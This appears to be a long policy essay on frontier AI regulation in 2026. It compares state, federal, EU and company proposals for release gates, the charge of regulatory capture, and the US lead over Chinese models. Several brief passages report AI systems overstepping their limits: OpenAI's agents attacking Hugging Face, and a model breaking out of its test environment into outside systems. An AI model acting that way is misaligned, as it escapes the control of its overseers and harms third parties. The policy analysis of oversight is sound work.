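OpenAI's general statements on regulation have changed several times. In 2023, according to CSIS, it called for governments to license powerful models. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. In May 2026, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought AI companies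 needed light regulation. Four months later, he asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

### A bill with a release gate

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, went further than the state laws that followed it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

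Most large developers opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. He argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety instead. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

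Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024, it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. One of its main objections was to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he wasn't certain. Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but in 2024 it asked for a bill that gave the state less power to act in advance.

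Amodei explained the change in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear how best to test for the risks, and that a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. The argument is reasonable, and it also suited a company that was about to release many models. The letters can't show whether the argument or the company's interest mattered more.

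Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Supporters of frontier rules usually defend that size limit as protection for small companies. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires developers to be able to shut their models down.

### Laws that require disclosure

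Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release. Anthropic endorsed it a few days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI's record is less clear. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that the company "has supported" SB 53, while The Next Web reports that OpenAI originally opposed the law and later tried to toughen it. Before the vote, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government, which would have made the law nearly redundant for OpenAI.

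In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic took no official position at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly worried that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Amodei now lists the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

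According to CSIS, legislators included compulsory third-party evaluation in the first version of New York's RAISE and added it to California's SB 53 in July 2025, but removed it from both bills before they were final. It was the strongest outside check in either bill. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, which is stricter on this point than the New York and California laws.

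A disclosure law can also lead a company to write a document only to comply with it. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A company may have good reasons to keep separate documents, since it risks a fine for breaking whatever it files with the state. But readers of the legal document may then learn less about what the company intends.

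In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that two of them help build a profession of independent assessors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating organisations that can assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers.

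OpenAI risked almost nothing by endorsing these two bills. The legislature had already passed both, and Newsom signed them on September 9, the day OpenAI announced its support, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The other two bills, on chatbots for children and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, were still awaiting his decision. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't endorsed some of the four before, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind.

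### The European code

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding duties for general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer should go ahead with one of its most advanced models only if it judges the risks acceptable. This can hold up a release, though the company makes the first judgement. The Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

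OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. CSIS judges that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

The Next Web notes that OpenAI's September requests to Congress closely resemble rules that the EU has already enacted, has since agreed to cut back, and enforces with a team of 36 people. OpenAI had therefore promised to do much of this in Europe before it asked Congress for the same rules. The rules would still matter in the United States because they would also bind Meta and any other developer that had declined to sign in Europe.

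| Measure | Can it stop a release? | Developers for | Developers against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | yes | xAI's Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53 (2025) | no | Anthropic; OpenAI later | OpenAI at first, according to The Next Web |
| EU code (2025) | yes, mostly by the developer's own judgement | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; xAI in part | Meta |
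| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | not in the final version | Anthropic and OpenAI, in the end | Anthropic had doubts at first |
| SB 315 (2026) | no | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | no | OpenAI | |

### Campaign money

The industry's political spending is less flattering than its endorsements. Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, campaigns against state AI rules. Its backers include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The Next Web reports that the group has also pledged $5 million for the governor's race in Florida, where the attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for AI companies.

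OpenAI says it supports the RAISE Act, while its president, Greg Brockman, funds a campaign against the law's sponsor. Brockman is spending his own money, and OpenAI's staff have lobbied for state bills. But a legislator considering a strict bill will probably take the campaign more seriously than the endorsement.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to the reporter Teddy Schleifer, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Thezvi reads the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground.

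Lobbying disclosures are harder to interpret because the totals cover every subject from taxes to chips and don't show which side a company took on a bill. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000.

### From disclosure to blocking

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require developers to submit a model to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the blueprint clause by clause and found that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The evaluation would be mandatory, but closer to a duty to disclose than to a requirement to get approval before release.

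The deadline matters because CAISI is small. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* gives its budget as $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the president's AI plan. Suppose that CAISI can properly examine six models a year and developers submit 20. If CAISI has a deadline and no power to block releases, the other 14 go on sale with at most a partial examination. If the law required models to pass before release, those 14 would have to wait, and the developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget.

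Amodei's June essay, published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, called for the stronger version, in which a failed test can stop a release. The accompanying legislative framework is less definite. Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, listed several options, and accepted that governments might start with a lighter one. The framework calls for developers to engage an outside evaluator regularly, but not before each release. One of its grounds for intervention is that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk, so the agency might act after customers already have the model.

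OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position in its September statement. Lehane asked for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, and said that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among his requests to Congress, but his post mentions such a requirement only as one OpenAI had introduced internally for Astra. He asked for binding rules but did not clearly ask for governments to have the power to block a release.

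At the end of November, Amodei went further than either company had in June. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before they start to train it and before they use it internally, as well as before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government body, or outsiders it has approved, would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop a release, training or internal use.
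- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- A model that reached a given level of ability would have to meet a matching safety standard, or the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The last principle would make the central promise of a safety framework legally binding, so a developer could no longer move its capability threshold when a model crossed it.

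Some people consider even this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The article nevertheless finds Amodei's plan more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Between the June essay and the November principles, Anthropic circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy in October. The bill would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to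 ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and other agencies could not suspend it themselves.

The word "imminent" could have made the power very hard to use. If evaluators found a 20% chance that a model would help somebody kill 1,000 people within two years, the expected toll would be 200 deaths, four times the bill's figure of 50. But a judge might reasonably decide that a danger spread over two years isn't imminent, and the model would stay on sale. Commerce would also have had to explain why no milder measure would be enough, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026).

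Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He also thought it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the draft would let developers write and loosen their own safety criteria. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

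Anthropic had a reason to distrust officials. CNA reports that the government banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock said that even someone who takes safety seriously might want a judge involved if they feared that a president would punish a company he disliked. That is a fair defence of involving a judge, but it doesn't explain why the risk must also be imminent.

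Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in October. He said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but the standard of proof can't be so high that the government never uses the power. He also pointed to changes that followed the summer's break-ins, under which the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require a developer to report when a model broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems. Even thezvi welcomed the change on internal use as a big improvement. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)), so a rule that covered only deployment wouldn't apply to a developer's own use.

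Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading AI laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Anthropic's draft might still have applied, since its standard is based on the risk of harm rather than harm already done. But the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident so far, would probably not have met that standard. A court would probably also not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on its own.

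The table compares the main federal proposals of 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release? | What happens to state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | nobody | Congress copies their common core, then overrides them |
| Anthropic's framework, June | an agency or a court | overridden only if the federal law is very strong |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | overridden less than in Anthropic's draft |
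| Anthropic's draft bill, October | a judge, if Commerce asks | overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Amodei's principles, November | government authorities | free to go further in most areas |

### The charge of protecting incumbents

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends a regulator to its own benefit, for instance by getting it to keep out new competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. Ben Horowitz and his business partner Marc Andreessen had written in 2024 that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat" to small technology companies, which lack the lawyers and lobbyists of the large ones.

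Freedom Bunker quotes a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, whose start-up Argil makes AI video tools. He says such rules let incumbents write the terms and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" at China's expense.

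The writer Cory Doctorow regards much of the talk about all-powerful AI as advertising, because it makes the products sound more capable than they are. He has long argued that a handful of big companies can capture a regulator more easily than hundreds of small ones, since it is easier for a few to agree on what to ask for. He wants to break up the big companies while continuing to regulate them.

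Developers of open models had a more technical objection to SB 1047. They can't recall downloaded copies, so a duty to be able to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing large open models. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control, but many open-model developers still opposed the bill.

### What compliance costs a smaller company

Compliance can cost nearly the same for a small developer as for a large one. If a law required 40 extra staff at $300,000 each, $5 million of outside evaluation and $3 million of audits, a company would spend $20 million a year regardless of its revenue.

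| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $80 billion | 0.025% |

The first company might have to close, while the third, about the size of Anthropic, would hardly be affected. The critics' charge rests on this difference. The Next Web makes a related point about OpenAI's September list, which consists almost entirely of things a large laboratory already does. A law requiring those things would cost the leading companies little, but a newcomer would have to set up a new department.

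Supporters reply that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and is also large, with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. In the example, the first company would pay nothing. A covered company would pay at most 4% of its revenue or 2% of its research budget. Lehane's proposal has a similar limit. A start-up like Argil would almost certainly be exempt, so Le Pogam's objection is weak if he means his own costs, but stronger if he means those of a future company that wants to challenge OpenAI.

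Khan compares the requirements to a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier, and says their effect depends on where the threshold lies and who pays. A sharp threshold can also discourage growth, because a company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million spends all of the extra $20 million on compliance. Legislators could phase in the duties as revenue rises from, say, $500 million to $2 billion, or pay for the outside evaluation from public funds.

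The best-known published estimate of compliance costs is much lower than $20 million, but it concerns a different kind of rule. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI products, such as software that ranks job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. Testing whether a frontier model can help make a weapon surely costs more. But even ten times the upper estimate would be less than 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. On this evidence, paperwork alone is unlikely to keep out a serious competitor, because training one model can cost far more.

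### What a gate costs the leader

Unlike the cost of paperwork, the cost of a release gate grows with the size of the company. If a new model adds 10% to Anthropic's revenue, as assumed earlier, a 90-day delay would cost the company about $2 billion, or 100 times the compliance cost in the example. The gate would also bind the leading companies first, because their models are closest to the thresholds. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would therefore do better to support more paperwork requirements.

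The same delay could still hurt newcomers more. Anthropic would keep selling its current models for those 90 days. A new developer that spends $100 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up about $300 million while it waited, and might run out of money.

A required test that delays every company equally doesn't change who leads. If one company finishes a model in January and its rival finishes an equally good one in March, a 30-day test moves the releases to February and April, still two months apart. But if the government has tested the leader's models before and clears them in 30 days, while a newcomer's take 60, the leader gains 30 days, more than half the typical seven-week lead. Deadlines that bind the government would limit this advantage, but only if the evaluators have enough staff to meet them.

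### Signs of capture

A company's self-interest is poor evidence about whether a rule is good. The maker of a smoke alarm profits from a law that requires one in every home, and the law may still save lives. Political scientists call an alliance between those who profit from a rule and those who support it on principle "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers and the churches that both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The opponents of regulation have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that would like to avoid the rules, and Meta has frontier models of its own. The text of a bill is a better guide than anyone's motives, and three features of it are especially important.

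The first is a licence that newcomers can't realistically get. OpenAI's 2023 idea of licensing powerful models carried this risk. The main proposals of 2026 don't license developers, though the FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators. But a release gate can work like a licence if passing it depends on good relations with officials. This is already a risk, even without a statute. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic obtained informal government approval for their latest models in mid-2026, after negotiations with several agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other. The White House denied having approved or rejected OpenAI's release. A published test with a right of appeal would probably be easier for a newcomer than a private negotiation.

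Rules that companies write for themselves are another warning sign. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates, and auditors would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own framework. Khan accepts that the companies know things the government doesn't, but notes that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whichever party knows most. She recommends the ordinary protections of administrative law, such as public comment and written reasons for every change. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness if Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that developers could relax their own criteria.

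The third sign is a weaker federal law that cancels stricter state laws (preemption), and this is where the companies' record is worst. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress adopt the core requirements that the state laws share, then override those laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides them before CAISI has working tests, neither state nor federal protection will exist for a time.

Anthropic contradicted itself on whether federal law should override state AI rules. In June 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state rules as "far too blunt an instrument" (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A year later, the company's framework allowed preemption only under a rigorous federal regime. Yet its October draft bill, which critics found weaker than the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident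 reports (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). Cimino promised to revise that provision. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz reports.

The draft left some important state powers in place, including common law liability. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Lawsuits can therefore be a serious threat even in states without a frontier AI law. Amodei says that obeying a federal law shouldn't shield a company from paying for harm it carelessly causes. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for such a shield.

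How evaluators should be paid is still unsettled. The draft let developers pay them directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June framework had suggested addressing this with a common fund to pay evaluators, public ratings of their work, and random assignment of the best ones to developers. Cimino said in October that the company was still considering how to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

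## Would foreign rivals or open models take the lead?

An American law can make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wait for better safeguards, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Most Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models, so nobody can recall them or force users to keep the safeguards. Opponents of release requirements conclude that a delay would give up America's lead without keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

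### The case against any delay

Mark Zuckerberg argued in an August 2026 essay that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership while foreign models raced ahead. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he worries more about one government or company controlling AI than about the specific dangers that others warn of. He wants Washington to remove the hurdles that American open models face rather than ban Chinese ones, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports. Meta would benefit, since it announced new open models on the same day as the essay.

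Officials make a similar case. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Bessent overstated the point when he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

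Zuckerberg's opposition to delays is also not absolute. In September, he called Meta's delay of its Muse agent "clearly the right thing" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). If a month's delay were so dangerous for the country, Meta's would have been dangerous too. He could reply that a company knows better than Congress when to wait, but that is an objection to legal requirements rather than to delays.

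### How far behind the rivals are

Amodei, Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute have published estimates of the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* report two more figures from Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese models | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
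| Epoch AI, average (in ChinaTalk) | publicly released American and Chinese models | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open models and the frontier | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | two Chinese open models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI (in Tom's Hardware) | GLM 5.3, from China's Zhipu, and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. Amodei gives a rough upper limit, not an average. Epoch AI's four-month figure covers open models from any developer, and the British figure covers one kind of task.

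Most such estimates also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward gap from the forward gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the best American model has gained 12 points in six months, and the best Chinese model is now where the American one was at the start. The backward gap is six months. But if the Chinese developer gains 1.5 points a month, it will need eight months to reach today's American model. A delay uses up the forward gap, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future speed.

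Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can change by months without either country speeding up, because they depend on when models are released. If a Chinese developer releases a model every four months, each as good as the best American model of five months earlier, the gap is five months on release day and almost nine just before the next release.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk's writer estimates that including them would add about two months to Epoch AI's average, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. However, Chinese developers seem to be closest to American ones in programming, which matters most for cyberattacks and for building the next model. In April, the White House said that models trained on copied American output match the originals only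 on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

### What a single delay uses up

The next table shows how many months of lead the American developer would have left after one delay if it stopped all progress while its rival kept going at full speed. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, Anthropic postponed its pretraining by at least six weeks, and the longest waiting period Amodei has proposed is 90 days.

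| Lead before the delay | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 months | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 11.5 | 10.6 | 9.0 |

All of these delays are shorter than the shortest lead, so the month-long delay that Zuckerberg warns about wouldn't by itself put foreign models ahead. But a 90-day delay would leave only a small lead over open models.

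The table also assumes the worst kind of delay, one that holds up development as well as release. If a developer only holds back a release and keeps working, its best model stays as far ahead as before, and only its lead among models on sale shrinks. Militaries and intelligence agencies care mainly about the lead in best models, while customers care mainly about the lead in models they can buy. A smaller lead on sale could send some customers to free Chinese models, which are already popular in the United States. But ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue American developers lost would necessarily go to Chinese ones, and 80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

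### Would followers slow down too?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from the United States.

Distillation is one important way for Chinese developers to draw on American work. A developer sends questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few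 months after the leaders do, or steal research secrets.

ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate of how much distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps Chinese developers. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes. If American developers held back every model for another six months, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point about slower development, which would also leave less for spies to steal.

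Foreign rivals or open models could plausibly take the lead if delays were long, but this is less likely if they were short. A Chinese developer that is seven months behind still has seven months' worth of better American models to learn from, so a six-week delay in the next American release may not slow it at first. The gap would narrow, then perhaps partly reopen. Announcing a model without releasing it also shows rivals what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

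Measures against distillation further weaken the argument that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap between American and Chinese developers could almost double without distillation. But Chinese developers would then rely on their own chips and researchers, so an American slowdown would do little to slow them.

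### Chips and stolen weights

Export controls might widen America's lead enough for its companies to delay releases without losing it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since the controls weaken its competitors, but the 16-to-1 difference in computing power supports it.

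The Commerce Department tightened the rules on November 16, including those for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the best that China is allowed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that the gap could grow from the present six to seven months to nine if distillation also becomes harder. The extra two to three months would offset roughly one 90-day delay. This is only a forecast, though, and DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei chips.

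American developers' advantage in computing power also makes their lead more durable than it looks. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount, then one doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Developers that gave up half their computing power to slow themselves down would therefore lose about 3.25 months of their lead rather than half of it.

A wider lead helps safety only if someone eventually uses it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Without a specific target, the goal of getting further ahead first can justify putting off a slowdown forever.

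Theft could reduce the American lead far more than any of these delays. A spy who copied the best American model would immediately wipe out the lead in that model. Six weeks spent on security can therefore protect the lead, but stopping development for that long would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. For someone who cares only about the lead, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by about 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. If rivals progressed at half speed in the meantime, 10 points would be enough. If development continues while only the release waits, the security work uses up almost none of the lead in the best models, provided that nobody steals the unreleased one.

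Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety rules would reduce America's lead only slightly compared with how much chips and security add to it. That was easy to defend for the rules it discussed, which were mostly about disclosure, but requiring models to pass safety tests before release could reduce the lead more.

### What the two governments have agreed

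Since 2023, China has required developers to pass a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, though the assessment deals largely with forbidden content. Chinese developers still release models quickly, which suggests that these rules don't slow them much.

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent said in November that the two sides would also share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*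 (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved when AI makes military decisions. Trump said afterwards that both countries wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. For now, American lawmakers can't count on China to wait if American developers delay their releases.

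### A delay with every model

In his first essay on pacing, which Qian quotes, Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Repeated delays would use up that lead much sooner than a single delay.

If a company holds back every release for 90 days, its lead among models on sale shrinks by 90 days once, rather than with each release, unless each delay also pushes back the next model. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. This would delay the successor somewhat, though researchers could still use older models in the meantime.

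The table shows how many consecutive full delays American developers could take before a rival caught up, if each delay stopped all their progress and their lead never grew back between delays.

| Lead at the start | 2 weeks each | 6 weeks each | 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 months | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 months | 26 | 8 | 4 |

So a seven-month lead would run out during the third 90-day delay. If rivals advanced at half speed during the delays, it would last until the fifth. American developers might also regain ground between delays because they have more computing power. If they developed a much more capable model once a year and extended their lead by three months between delays, they could wait 90 days before each release without losing the lead.

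If Chinese developers caught up with American ones, they would have nobody left to copy, and thezvi doubts that they would then push the frontier much further. He therefore thinks American developers can be more cautious than Amodei believes they can. He may be right, but testing this would be risky, because by then Chinese developers might have more chips and better models to help with their research.

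Withholding a model can limit misuse until an open model matches it. If that takes four months, the developer can keep a dangerous ability from criminals for about that long, giving hospitals and software companies time to repair their systems. Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos Preview lasted about four months. A longer hold would protect the public further only if it also delayed the matching open model, or if defenders needed more time and had access to the withheld model in the meantime.

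## How could companies slow down together?

When several developers delay together, each loses less than it would by delaying alone, because none loses customers to the others. But they first have to agree on what to delay and for how long. A fishing quota has all the parts that such an agreement needs. Fleets that share a stock of cod need a measure (tonnes landed), a limit (say 100 tonnes each), a condition for raising the limit (the cod have recovered), a way to check (inspectors at the harbour) and a consequence for cheating (the boat loses its licence). Without inspections, every captain would suspect the others of landing more than they reported, and would soon do the same.

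AI companies that agree to postpone their models without government backing might break antitrust law, since they would be competitors agreeing to sell less. Fishing captains who set a quota among themselves might break it for the same reason.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a joint pause could count as a restriction of output and so be illegal *per se*.

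Courts might not apply the harsher rule to a pause. They sometimes avoid it when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product without some cooperation, as sports teams can't play without common rules. But a pause might still be illegal under the rule of reason. Only benefits to competition count under that rule, so the companies might have to argue that a pause gives customers a better product, rather than that it prevents a disaster.

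A joint slowdown depends heavily on who decides that a company must stop. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. That developer stops work on the model, and the others stop work on similar models until there are adequate precautions. Felstead examines four versions of this scheme.

| Version | Why the other developers pause | Legal risk |
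|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | public pressure | low, because they have no agreement |
| Contract between developers | they promised one another | high |
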